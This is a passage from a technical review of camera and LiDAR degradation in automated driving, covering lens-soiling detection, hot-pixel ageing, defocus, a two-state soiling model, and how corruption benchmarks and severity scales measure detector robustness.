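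The SoilingNet network divided images into tiles of 64 by 64 pixels and detected about 99% of the soiled ones. But between 29% and 41% of the tiles it flagged, depending on the camera, were clean. It often misclassified blur from fast driving as transparent soiling.

*WoodScape* (Yogamani, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) is a dataset from four fisheye cameras that includes 5,000 soiling images. It was the first public dataset of its kind, and researchers still use it.

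A tile often contains several kinds of dirt, which a single label can't express. In *TiledSoilingNet*, Das, Křížek and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a network to estimate coverage, the fraction of a tile's pixels in each of four classes (clean, transparent, semi-transparent and opaque). They point out that a system which keeps only the top class can call a tile clean when the clean class scores 47% and the three soiled classes total 53%. The dataset had 105,987 images, split between training and testing, and the typical error in coverage was about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. When limited to one class per tile, the network correctly classified 91% of clean tiles and 89% of opaque ones, but only 58% of transparent ones. It often mistook clouds and sun glare for opaque dirt.

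These numbers are now several years old, and a later audit, *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025), found problems in the public data. The 5,000 images come in runs of seven or eight frames from the same scene, so they cover only about 670 scenes. The official split puts frames from one run into both the training and the test set, so a network can score well on dirt patterns it has already seen. The audit also found 685 images with clearly wrong labels, 519 with ambiguous ones, and about 1,375 in which annotators had mixed up transparent and semi-transparent. If these groups don't overlap, they make up about half of the dataset.

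Beránek and colleagues proposed a clearer rule, under which transparent soiling leaves lines and shapes intact and semi-transparent soiling distorts them. They then made a new split by scene and trained nine networks to label every pixel. The best got 94.0% of pixels right, against 87.4% for TiledSoilingNet. They warn that the comparison is indirect because the two used different amounts of data. The tasks also differ, because TiledSoilingNet chooses one class per tile. Beránek and colleagues describe these tiles as 4 by 4 pixels, but the tile counts Das and colleagues report for each camera are all multiples of 16, which fits a grid of 4 by 4 tiles per image. Choosing one class for a sixteenth of an image is harder than choosing one for a pixel, so the difference in task probably explains some of the gap.

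Training on corrected labels barely changed the scores, and the strictest selection lowered most of them because it left far fewer images. The test set kept its original labels, though, so a network that had learned to label dirt correctly would sometimes have been scored as wrong.

### Generated dirt and photographed overlays

Real dirt has a drawback even when the labels are good, which is that nobody has a clean copy of the same image to compare. *Let's Get Dirty* gets around this by adding dirt to clean images in three steps:

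1. CycleGAN, the image-translation network that also drew rain, produces a soiled version of the whole image.
2. A second network marks the dirt in that version. Blurring its output gives a mask m, between 0 and 1, with soft edges.
3. The original and soiled images are blended as (1 − m) × original + m × soiled, so everything outside the mask stays as it was.

The blend matches the optical formula, although m and S come from a network rather than from measurement. The mask also serves as a label, so the image needs no manual labelling. This version does not work well for water. A variant, DirtyGAN, generates new masks by interpolating between real ones, and can shift them gradually from frame to frame to imitate running drops.

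Adding 8,000 generated images to 8,000 real ones raised a dirt-detection network's accuracy from 74% to 92% on 2,000 real test images. Standard augmentations such as flipping and contrast changes raised it only to 78%, and training on generated images alone gave 47%. If the test and training images shared scenes, as they do in WoodScape's public split, part of the gain could come from dirt patterns that appear in both sets.

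Uřičář and colleagues also measured how generated dirt affects a network that labels road, cars and other parts of a street scene. The network's score, the average overlap between predicted and true regions, fell from 56.6% on clean images to 34.8% on soiled ones. Training on soiled images raised the score on soiled images to 48.2% but lowered it on clean ones to 52.1%. The training labels included the area behind the dirt, so the network learned to fill in what the dirt hid. This usually works for a road surface, but it is dangerous if the dirt hides a child, because the network may label the area as empty road.

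Overlays use photographs of actual dirt instead of a generator. In *PriorEye*, Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini (2026) laid five transparent overlays, captured with a real camera, over the images in NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark that scores planned paths for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. They added the brightness of the handprints to the image and blended in the other overlays with a mask. PriorEye is an add-on that gives a planner old street-level photographs of the route ahead.

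| Overlay | Score of the planner alone | Score with PriorEye |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| Mild mud | 42.3 | 47.9 |
| Handprints | 40.3 | 45.4 |
| Fingerprints | 40.0 | 45.1 |
| Frost | 34.6 | 38.1 |
| Heavy mud | 21.0 | 32.8 |

Heavy mud reduced the planner's score by 53%, or by 33% with PriorEye. Old photographs can show that there is a crossing behind the mud, but not whether anyone is on it now.

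Mild mud did less harm than fingerprints, perhaps because a small patch of mud leaves the rest of the image sharp, while grease spreads over a wide area. If so, the type of dirt matters as well as the amount. The overlays are not enough to confirm this, because they have only two settings for mud and one for each other kind of dirt, which is too few to show how the score falls as coverage rises. Simple blending also leaves the scene behind the grease sharp, whereas grease on a real lens would blur it.

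### Hot pixels

Ageing is best documented for hot pixels, permanently damaged pixels that add a signal of their own even in darkness. *Image Degradation due to Interacting Adjacent Hot Pixels* attributes them to cosmic rays. Cosmic rays also hit parked cars, so the number of hot pixels should depend on the sensor's age and hardly at all on the car's mileage.

A group led by Glenn Chapman at Simon Fraser University in Canada has tested more than 30 cameras over 15 years. The group takes pictures in the dark at increasing exposure times and fits a straight line to the brightness of each suspected hot pixel. A hot pixel gets steadily brighter with exposure time, whereas noise varies irregularly. The group counts a pixel as hot if the line's slope or starting value is more than three times its margin of error.

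Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *Empirical formula for rates of hot pixel defects*, found that the growth rate follows a power law in pixel size and sensitivity. Coelho Silva Meneses (2021), in *What Creates Noticeable Defects on Digital Imagers?*, gives a later version that includes phone cameras:

D = 10^(−1.12) × S^(−3.15) × ISO^0.522

D is the number of new hot pixels per year on each square millimetre of sensor, S is the pixel width in micrometres, and ISO is the sensitivity setting. Halving the pixel width multiplies D by about nine. If the number of pixels stays the same, the sensor's area shrinks to a quarter, so the whole sensor gains hot pixels a little over twice as fast.

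By this formula, a hypothetical car camera with 3840 by 2160 pixels, each 2 micrometres wide, would develop 0.28 new hot pixels per square millimetre per year at ISO 800. Its sensor has an area of 33 square millimetres, so it would gain about nine hot pixels a year and have around 140 after 15 years.

Even when only 140 of a camera's eight million pixels are hot, its colour processing spreads the damage to neighbouring pixels, as it does with noise, and JPEG compression spreads it further. Coelho Silva Meneses shows that the effect is much worse when two hot pixels fall within a square of 5 by 5 pixels. If the 140 hot pixels are scattered at random, the chance of at least one such pair is about 9%. A simulator should therefore add hot pixels to the raw sensor values, before the colour processing, with a brightness that grows with exposure time.

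The formula comes from consumer cameras. Sensors in cars often run hotter, which makes hot pixels brighter, but camera software can replace known hot pixels with an average of their neighbours. The figure of 140 is therefore not a forecast for a particular vehicle, and the formula doesn't estimate how much that number of hot pixels would impair a modern detector.

### Focus, windscreens, LiDAR and calibration

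There is much less evidence about how quickly cameras lose focus than about how the loss affects detection. Pandey, Kühn and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect of age-induced defocus on object detection performance*, modified an automotive camera to move its sensor relative to the lens, from +30 to −50 micrometres in nine steps. They photographed a fixed scene of people, bicycles and cars from distances between 100 metres and 2 metres. Detectors performed well despite defocus when the scene was up to 40 metres away. At 60 metres they performed acceptably only when the defocus was small, and farther away they found fewer than half of the objects. False detections stayed rare, so blur mostly causes detectors to miss objects.

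Pandey and colleagues set the defocus by hand, so their experiment can't show how many years a camera takes to drift by 30 micrometres. Heat also complicates the measurement. In *Evaluation of thermally induced change in sharpness of automotive cameras*, Pandey, Unruh and colleagues heated ten lenses from room temperature to 85°C and saw a change of about 10% in how much contrast the lenses preserved in fine detail. An engineer comparing summer and winter measurements could therefore mistake the effect of heat for ageing.

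Windscreens are harder still to model. According to *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms* (2023), neither of the car industry's two measurement techniques can isolate the windscreen's own effect on image sharpness. Without a way to measure that effect in a new windscreen, engineers can hardly track how it changes over years of grit and wiper marks.

For LiDAR, Kettelgerdes (2023) built a test bench that ages the sensor through repeated heating and cooling while recording its output power, beam shape, dead pixels and calibration. A student thesis, *Entwicklung einer Vorhersagemethode der verbleibenden Nutzungsdauer von Bildsensoren*, similarly uses thermal shocks to predict the remaining life of a camera sensor. Such tests can show what wears out and in what order. To convert test cycles into years of use, engineers also need to know how many comparable cycles a car goes through in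 service.

Some ageing is easy to simulate. Plastic lenses can yellow, which a simulator can imitate by lowering the blue values. Scratches on a LiDAR cover weaken the pulse, just as a dirty film does. To imitate calibration drift, the simulator rotates the camera slightly. A rotation of half a degree shifts the apparent position of an object 50 metres away by 44 centimetres, enough to put a cyclist on the wrong side of a lane marking. Public measurements of these changes in ordinary cars are scarce, so their rates are poorly known and any distribution over them is mostly an assumption.

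### Faults and insufficiencies

ISO 21448 covers a muddy lens and ISO 26262 covers a dead camera, but ageing does not fit clearly under either. Possenti and colleagues assign worn hardware to ISO 26262, which works only when the wear amounts to a malfunction of the electronics.

Suppose the camera's specification tolerates 200 hot pixels, but the detector starts missing distant pedestrians at 150. A camera with 170 is within specification, so the ISO 26262 analysis may omit it, and the ISO 21448 team may also miss it if they tested only with new cameras. A worn windscreen may be missed in the same way, since it is not an electronic component.

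Fleck, May and colleagues (2021), in *Data driven degradation of automotive sensors and effect analysis*, identified the combined effect of sensor degradation on AI processing as a gap in validation. They argue that relevant degradation goes well beyond the stress tests that sensors undergo. A sensible way to close the gap is to specify a limit for each kind of wear, test the detector up to that limit, and treat anything beyond it as a fault.

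### Soiling as a process with memory

Whether a lens is dirty now depends heavily on whether it was dirty ten minutes ago, even if the rain has since stopped. The simplest model has two states, clean and soiled, with a constant rate of switching in each direction.

As an invented example, suppose a lens gets soiled once per 200 clean driving hours and stays soiled for 2 driving hours on average. The rate of soiling is λ = 1/200 per hour and the rate of cleaning is μ = 1/2 per hour. In the long run, the lens must become soiled as often as it becomes clean, so if π is the soiled share of driving time,

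(1 − π)λ = πμ, which gives π = λ/(λ + μ) = 0.005/0.505 ≈ 1%

Dividing the 2 soiled hours by the full 202-hour cycle gives the same answer. The answer depends only on the two average durations, so it holds even if the actual durations vary in some other way.

If the lens is soiled now, the probability that it is soiled t driving hours later is

π + (1 − π) exp(−(λ + μ)t)

A lens that is dirty now has a 92% chance of being dirty ten minutes later and a 78% chance half an hour later, compared with 1% for a lens picked at random. A test that soils a random 1% of frames would match the overall share of dirty frames but not how they cluster, because nearly every dirty frame would have clean ones on either side. Software that combines several frames could use the clean ones to recover in the test, but fail on the road. Testers should keep the dirt in place for whole sequences.

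### Cleaning and detection

Automatic cleaning shortens soiled periods only when it is triggered. Suppose a washer clears the lens in three minutes on average if a detector registers the dirt, and the dirt otherwise stays for the usual two hours.

| Share of soiling events detected | Average soiled time per event | Soiled share of driving time | Part of the soiled time that comes from missed events |
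|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours | 0.99% | 100% |
| Two thirds | 42 minutes | 0.35% | 95% |
| 90% | 15 minutes | 0.12% | 82% |
| All | 3 minutes | 0.02% | 0% |

Better detection greatly reduces the time a sensor spends soiled, but unless detection is nearly perfect, the soiling goes undetected for most of the soiled time that remains. NHTSA suspects that Tesla's FSD has the same kind of weakness.

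A detector may also work only for the kinds of dirt it was designed to detect. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, built a simple monitor for surveillance cameras to detect sudden lighting changes and coverings that erase the image's texture. On one public dataset, it detected 67% of the events it was designed for and 1.6% of the others.

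False alarms matter because they use up washer water, which in SoilingNet's system is warmed and sprayed from a tank that someone has to refill. In TiledSoilingNet's test, where a third of the tiles were dirty, the model classified about 9% of the clean tiles as soiled. If only 1% of tiles were dirty, the same error rate would mean that roughly nine in ten flagged tiles were clean. Requiring several detections in a row would reduce false alarms from passing clouds, but would not help much with those from a low sun that stays in view for minutes.

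Ma and colleagues recorded no false alarms in 9.09 hours of video, but the true rate could still be as high as about one every three hours (at 95% confidence). In the invented example, this would mean up to 66 needless washes for every real soiling event.

*A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026), which proposes blowing water off the lens, notes that an ultrasonic cleaner needs its own power supply and electronics for a single camera, and that water-repellent sprays work only temporarily. In the two-state model, a repellent coating lowers λ and a washer raises μ. As a coating wears off, λ rises again, so ageing can change how often soiling occurs.

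### The age of the fleet

The share of driving time with a soiled lens levels off because lenses get clean again. Hot pixels and scratches remain until someone replaces the part, so they become more common as vehicles age.

A detector might work with sensors up to ten years old but not with older ones. If an operator replaces its cars steadily and scraps each one at 15 years, a third of its fleet is always past the limit. If an operator buys all its cars in the same year, none are past the limit for the first ten years, and then all of them are. Averaged over 15 years, both fleets have the same share of cars past the limit, but the second operator's records from the first nine years would contain no example of the problem.

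A young fleet cannot supply real data on old sensors. Developers have to age sensors artificially, buy old ones, or simulate the wear. They then have to weight the results by the fleet's expected age in each future year. They also need to record when a workshop replaces a windscreen or camera, because a twelve-year-old car may have a one-year-old lens.

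## What corruption benchmarks contain and measure

Researchers who compare detectors in bad conditions usually use a corruption benchmark rather than write their own fog or dirt simulators. A corruption benchmark supplies clean recordings, programs that alter them at several strengths, and a rule for combining a model's results into one score. Most corruption benchmarks for driving copy the design of ImageNet-C, which tests how well neural networks name the main object in a photograph.

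### The ImageNet-C score

Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) and kept its design in their 2019 paper, which replaced the first. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to each photograph: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four of weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital changes (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severity levels, so every photograph has 75 altered versions.

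The score is the mean corruption error (mCE):

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c)]

mCE = [CE(1) + … + CE(15)] / 15

- E(s,c) is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong under corruption c at level s.
- A(s,c) is the same share for AlexNet, an early network that serves as the yardstick.

AlexNet therefore scores 100%, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7%.

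The score excludes clean images and weights every severity equally, as if the heaviest fog were as common as the lightest. Dividing by AlexNet's error rate also gives more weight to corruptions on which AlexNet made fewer errors. If AlexNet misclassified 60% of images under one corruption and 90% under another, an extra percentage point of error counts 1.5 times as much under the first.

Weighting the types of corruption differently can reverse a ranking. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, a version of VGG-19 beat ResNet-18 overall, with a mean corruption error of 81.6% against 84.7%. But ResNet-18 did better under glass blur, elastic distortion and pixelation, so it would be the better choice for someone whose images mostly have those corruptions. Both networks are long out of date, but the same thing can happen with newer models.

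Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative score, which subtracts each network's error on clean images from its error on corrupted ones to measure only the increase caused by corruption. By this measure, the ResNets were no more robust than AlexNet, although they made fewer errors on both clean and corrupted images.

### From photographs to driving data

Unlike a classifier, a car has to locate objects as well as name them, often with several sensors, so distance matters. The fog in ImageNet-C does not vary with distance. In their glare and occlusion benchmark, HIDE, Guo and Song apply the standard fog equation, using each pixel's height in the image to guess its distance. They treat lower pixels as closer, which is right for the ground on a flat road, and give everything above the horizon a fixed maximum distance. This needs no depth sensor, but the top of a lorry ten metres ahead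 can be above the horizon, where it gets as much fog as distant hills.

LiDAR needed its own corruptions, and *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) describes itself as the first attempt to benchmark LiDAR object detectors under a wide range of them, because earlier point-cloud sets had only 7 or 15 types. Robo3D tests only LiDAR, according to *MultiCorrupt* (2024), which corrupts both the camera and LiDAR data of nuScenes to test detectors that combine the two.

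A larger suite has 27 corruptions. Its makers applied them to three driving datasets to create KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C, according to *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024). Researchers still use the suite, for instance in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026).

Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Before You Fuse*, tested Focals Conv-F, a detector that combines camera and LiDAR data, on 20 of KITTI-C's corruptions at five levels. They measured average precision for cars, a score out of 100 that falls with missed cars and false detections. The detector scored 85.9 on clean data and 73.7 on average under corruption. That average greatly overstates its performance in snow (34.6), rain (42.0) and fog (45.1), which together account for over half of the total loss. Under most kinds of sensor noise, the detector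 scored above 80.

Relative scores can also mislead by making a less accurate detector look more robust. Thai and colleagues calculate the percentage of its clean score that a detector loses under corruption. MVX-Net, an older detector, averaged only about 67.5 under corruption, six points below Focals Conv-F. It still looks very slightly more robust on the relative measure, because it lost 14.1% of its clean score of 78.6, while Focals Conv-F lost 14.3% of its own. Thai and colleagues therefore advise reading the relative score together with the clean one.

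### DRIVE-C and its health index

A benchmark can contain many files but few distinct scenes. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applies 12 degradations, including fog, rain, glare, blur, lens occlusion, sensor noise and wrong exposure, at five levels to ten clean clips. This produces 600 corrupted clips with 76,800 frames. Each clip lasts 4.3 seconds, so the whole dataset comes from 43 seconds of driving, which Aher filmed in Michigan on two days in April 2026 with an action camera. The sample size for judging how well a detector works in fog generally is therefore closer to ten than to 76,800.

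Every corrupted frame in DRIVE-C has an exactly matching clean frame, so researchers can compare a detector's output on the two. The files also record the settings used to produce each corrupted frame. Researchers can't count the detector's misses directly, because the dataset has no boxes marking where the cars and pedestrians are.

The five levels correspond to the values 0.08, 0.18, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75 on a unitless scale. Aher describes level 1 as barely perceptible and level 5 as substantially impairing visibility, but does not state a range in metres for level 3 fog.

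Each clip also has a Global Sensor Health Index between 0 and 1, which Aher calculates from the severity level and a fixed weight for each type of degradation. Aher reports that the index falls steadily as severity rises for all 12 degradations and takes this as confirmation that it is well ordered, but this result is unsurprising given how the index is calculated. The index doesn't measure how much harder the images are for a detector.

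A network predicted the index poorly from the images alone. The correlation between its predictions and the true values was 0.34 overall, ranging from 0.77 for underexposure to −0.16 for sensor noise. Its average prediction for the lightest fog was 0.06, almost as low as the 0.03 for the heaviest. It also predicted 0.15 and 0.18 for two clean night clips, below the average of 0.28 for corrupted clips, so a monitor like this in a car would report a degraded camera on ordinary nights.

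### What "hard" fog and "hard" rain mean

The benchmark in RoboDriveVLM uses three levels, called easy, mid and hard. Liao and colleagues list the settings in an appendix, without units. They describe the LiDAR fog settings of 0.005, 0.02 and 0.06 as the meteorological optical range (MOR), which can't be right. In metres, these values would mean that visibility was between 0.5 and 6 centimetres and improved from easy to hard.

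The settings make sense as extinction coefficients per metre, which the fog simulator takes as input. Dividing 3 by each one gives visibilities of 600, 150 and 50 metres.

Liao and colleagues simulated rain and snow with LISA, which takes precipitation rates in millimetres per hour. The table gives the rain settings as visibility, converted with LISA's formula for how rain dims light.

| Setting | Easy | Mid | Hard |
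|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR fog, extinction per metre | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Visibility in that fog | 600 m | 150 m | 50 m |
| LiDAR rain, mm/h | 0.20 | 1.56 | 7.29 |
| Visibility in that rain | 25 km | 6.7 km | 2.5 km |
| LiDAR snow, mm/h | 0.20 | 1.56 | 7.29 |
| Camera fog, strength of grey mask | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Camera rain, density setting | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The hard rain is lighter than the 10 mm/h that Halder and colleagues call moderate, while the hard fog is dense. A model may therefore do better in hard rain than in hard fog only because the rain test is easier. The snow and rain settings are identical, but the same number means something very different for snow. If it refers to melted water, the hard snowfall rate is almost three times the heaviest in Hahner and colleagues' snowfall simulator.

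The camera and the LiDAR also get different fog. If the hard setting's grey mask has an opacity of 50%, it leaves half the contrast at every distance, whereas fog as dense as the LiDAR's would leave a camera only 5% of the contrast at 50 metres. The camera images also get a separate fog layer, whose strength has no physical unit either. A model that combines both sensors could learn to rely on the camera in this test when it shouldn't on a real foggy road.

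The easy level may not test much. One planner's average collision rate was 0.14% on clean data, in easy fog and in easy darkness, but rose to 0.21% in hard fog and 0.46% in hard darkness. An average over the three levels therefore gives a third of its weight to a level that made no visible difference to this planner.

In HIDE, dirt on the lens covers 8% of the image at level 1, rising in equal steps to 60% at level 5, so anyone can tell what a level means and compare it with dirt on a real lens.

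### Whether clean scores predict corrupted ones

Evidence is mixed on whether the best model on clean data is also the best in bad weather. If it always were, developers could choose a model without a corruption benchmark. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024) tested eight camera-only models that draw maps of lane markings and road edges, and found that robustness was highly correlated with accuracy on clean data. Snow reduced performance the most because it covers the markings.

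More recent results for other kinds of models show large changes in ranking. In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 11 driving models, most of which build on large vision-language models and plan a path from camera images. They scored each path from 0 to 100 with the NAVSIM benchmark, where a collision or leaving the road can reduce the score to zero. They repeated the test under nine corruptions, each at one fixed strength.

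Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings of models agree. It is the share of model pairs (55 for 11 models) that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Corruption | Agreement with the clean ranking (tau) | Pairs that change order, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.85 | 4 |
| Overexposure | 0.85 | 4 |
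| Half brightness | 0.82 | 5 |
| Motion blur | 0.82 | 5 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.78 | 6 |
| JPEG compression | 0.71 | 8 |
| Fog | 0.64 | 10 |
| Rain | 0.60 | 11 |
| Snow | 0.38 | 17 |
| Average score over all nine | 0.78 | 6 |

Some of these changes mean little, since the five best earlier models were within 0.83 points of one another on clean images. Others are too large to be due to chance. AutoVLA ranked sixth on clean images with 89.5 points but came last in both fog, with 59.2, and snow, with 56.9. OneVL, which ranked just below it on clean images, came second in snow with 86.1.

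The last row shows how averaging can mislead. Someone who saw only the average over the nine corruptions would conclude that the clean ranking holds up fairly well, because the other corruptions outweigh snow.

*RESBev* (2026) reports a similar reversal among models that draw an overhead map of the surroundings, scored by the overlap between the predicted and true maps. SimpleBEV scored 55.7 to BEVFormer's 46.7 on clean images, but 22.9 to 32.9 at the lightest of three snow levels and 12.6 to 24.4 at the heaviest. It seems best to assume that a ranking on clean images does not hold in bad weather until someone has tested it.

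### What a score can be used for

A corruption benchmark lets developers compare models on the same altered images, so a difference in scores comes from the models rather than the weather. A developer can also run the benchmark after each software update to see whether performance in simulated fog has got worse, or use the results for each corruption to find weak spots.

Scores can be compared fairly only if they were measured by the same procedure. Thai and colleagues list a published score of 85.3 in snow for another detector, RoboFusion-L, against the 34.6 they measured for Focals Conv-F. But they treat published scores only as context, because corruption recipes, severity levels and evaluation software differ between benchmarks. Fu and colleagues found that some papers let a model propose several paths and report the one that scores best against the correct answer, which a car wouldn't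 have when choosing its path. With six paths, this added 0.90 to 1.34 points for most of the models they tested, more than the gap between the five best earlier models.

The choice of measure matters too. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) let driving models adjust some of their own parameters while processing corrupted data. On nuScenes, this recovered 36% of the lost path accuracy and reversed 30% of the increase in collisions. On NAVSIM, it recovered only 9% of the lost score.

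A small loss under corruption can also mean that a model makes little use of the camera. When Fu and colleagues replaced every camera image with plain grey, an early version of the planner NoRD lost only 18.6 points, while AutoVLA and their own model, DriveBase, lost between 43 and 50. The same version of NoRD had the smallest average loss under motion blur, JPEG compression and noise, and scored slightly higher in simulated rain than on clean images. It was robust partly because it relied little on the camera, and its score of 76.6 on clean images was the lowest in the main comparison.

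A model can also lose fewer points by training on the test corruptions. When Fu and colleagues trained a planner on blurred and darkened images, its average loss under those two corruptions fell from 2.20 points to 0.38. In the one training run they checked, its loss under three corruptions it had not trained on fell by only 0.61 points. Almost all of that drop came from motion blur, which resembles the blur used in training. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on ImageNet-C's corruptions because such training can improve scores without much improving robustness to other corruptions. A developer who wants a safe car should train on fog, but then needs to test with a different fog model or real fog.

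A benchmark score does not account for how often each condition occurs in use, so it is not a failure rate. In *RESBev*, the model LSS scored 17.7, 8.3 and 4.8 at the three snow levels, a plain average of 10.3. If 90% of the snow a car meets were at the first level, 8% at the second and 2% at the third, the weighted average would be 16.7. To choose realistic weights, an engineer must know what snowfall each level represents and how often it occurs. Even then, the result would be an average overlap rather than a number of missed pedestrians per hour.

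Scores on recorded data may also fail to predict how a car drives. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) collected 41 camera and 31 LiDAR corruptions from earlier benchmarks. They applied these corruptions first to recordings and then to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat driving itself along a 450-metre city street. Some camera corruptions that caused small steering errors on the recordings made the real car leave its lane or collide. The loss of LiDAR detections was more consistent but only weakly predicted failures of the whole system.

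A recording can't show how errors build up, because the next image still comes from the correct path even after a model steers slightly wrong. In a moving car, the next image comes from a slightly wrong position, and the model has to recover from there. The study used a small steering network of an older design and a LiDAR detector based on simple clustering, so newer systems may recover better.

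The live tests simulated the effects of weather on LiDAR less realistically. Full physical models ran too slowly to keep up with the sensor, so Lambertenghi and colleagues used a simpler rule that deletes points at random, more often at greater distances, and adds false points close to the car.

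## How severity is measured and checked against real conditions

To use a benchmark result in a safety estimate, an engineer needs to know which real conditions the benchmark's severity levels correspond to. Researchers measure severity in four main ways: in physical units, by how much the image changes, by how much change people tolerate, and by the setting at which a detector first fails. No general formula converts one scale into another, because each measures something different.

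### Physical units

Weather services record visibility in metres and rainfall in millimetres per hour, so testers must use the same units to combine a detector's results with weather records. Testers measure the fog or rain around the vehicle, run the detector, and repeat at other intensities.

A rain machine's setting can differ from the rainfall it produces, so the rainfall has to be measured. Xia and colleagues cite figures from CARISSMA in which the actual rainfall is 13% below the setting at 10 mm/h and 38% below it at 50 mm/h. A detector that seems to have coped with a fivefold increase in rain between those settings has therefore faced only a 3.6-fold increase.

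Physical units measure a condition such as rainfall, but they don't measure how hard the resulting image is for a detector. That difficulty also depends on details that even a correct rainfall measurement leaves out, such as the size of the drops, how far away a pedestrian is and the colour of their coat.

### Measured change in the image

Another option is to compare the corrupted image with the clean one. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, use Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the visual information in an image survives in an altered copy. They define the visual change as

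Δ = 1 − VIF

and set it to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image. An untouched image has Δ = 0, and one that has lost all its information has Δ = 1.

Δ has an advantage over a simulator's own settings because it takes account of the starting image. Brightening every photograph by the same amount washes out the bright ones but makes objects in the dark ones easier to see, so Δ differs between them even though the setting is the same.

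In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) corrupted images at random settings and grouped them by Δ, the degree of change. They then fitted a curve of accuracy against Δ and used the area under it to measure robustness. They also divided the range of Δ, from 0 to 1, into 40 bins and counted how many contained at least 20 images from ImageNet-C. Coverage was low, so a network can have weaknesses at degrees of change that ImageNet-C hardly tests.

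The area under the curve weights every degree of change equally, so it reflects how often conditions really occur no better than ImageNet-C's equal weights do. Shen and colleagues note that users can choose other weights, such as more weight on heavy snow for a system in the Arctic.

Δ has two bigger drawbacks for driving. It requires a clean copy of the same image, which doesn't exist for a photograph taken in real fog, and it gives only one number for the whole picture. Fog can hide a pedestrian 80 metres away while leaving the road in front of the car nearly unchanged, and the pedestrian covers too few pixels to affect Δ much. Shen and colleagues add that VIF suits only changes to pixel values, so it can't measure a corruption that shifts or bends the image, as a drop of water on the lens does.

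### How much change people tolerate

Hu and colleagues used Δ to write requirements for vision software. Their principle is that a change that doesn't affect people's decisions shouldn't affect the software's, so they had to find out how much change people tolerate.

About 2,000 online participants saw images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether each one contained a car. The experiment covered eight kinds of change, with 1,000 pairs of clean and altered images for each, and five people judged every image. Hu and colleagues sorted the altered images by Δ and looked for the value at which participants became significantly less accurate than they were on the clean images.

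For frost, that value was 0.84. People's answers also stayed consistent with their answers for the clean images up to 0.91. The requirement is therefore that a classifier's accuracy does not drop with added frost up to Δ = 0.84.

The thresholds for accuracy ranged from 0.48 for colour jitter (random shifts in colour) to 0.98 for defocus blur. An image change of 0.6 can therefore be harmless for one type of change and harmful for another, so Δ alone is a poor measure of difficulty, even for people. Shen and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 7,718 people and 14 corruptions. Different types of noise had similar effects on people but different effects on neural networks.

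None of the 13 classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. These classifiers are now long out of date, and the test was also very strict. A classifier passed only if its drop in accuracy plus 1.645 times the uncertainty in that drop was zero or less. Under noise, for example, ResNet-50's accuracy dropped by 0.45 percentage points, with an uncertainty of 0.61 points, which gives a total of about 1.5 points. Even a classifier whose accuracy didn't drop at all would nearly always fail. Allowing a small drop, such as two points, would make the requirement more useful.

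The threshold is the point where accuracy measurably begins to fall, well before people stop recognising cars altogether. With more participants, a smaller drop would count as significant, so the threshold would be lower. It also depends on the images. For frost on the tiny images in the CIFAR-10 dataset, it was 0.61 instead of 0.84.

Drivers can look at a scene for longer than a fifth of a second and see it move, so the experiment may underestimate what people can do on the road. Human vision is also an incomplete standard for a car. If nobody can see a pedestrian 100 metres away in dense fog, the software can meet the requirement without detecting the pedestrian, but the car still has to avoid them.

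### The setting at which a detector first fails

In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) measure severity by its effect on a particular detector. They take a clean image and add simulated fog at 2.5% of full strength, then 5%, and so on, until the detector's output changes. An output counts as changed if the detector gives the object a different label or if the new box no longer overlaps the old one enough. The detector's score, from 0 to 1, is the average over all the images of the fog strength at which its output first changes.

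One study tested four detectors on 100 images with seven kinds of weather and lighting. Sixty of the images came from dashboard cameras and 40 from a general photo collection.

| Detector | Fog: average first failure | Fog: standard deviation | Snow: average first failure | Snow: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| YOLOv11s | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
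| YOLOv5s | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Detectron2 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

Pettersen and Zhu infer that relying on Faster R-CNN is dangerous when fog exceeds 70%. But 0.70 is the average fog strength at which the detector fails, so it has already failed on roughly half the images by that point. If the failure points follow a bell curve, 5% of images fail by a strength of about 0.40 for Faster R-CNN and about 0.16 for YOLOv11s. The two detectors are much further apart on this measure than their averages suggest, because the failure points of YOLOv11s vary more. Pettersen and Zhu do recommend considering the standard deviation along with the average.

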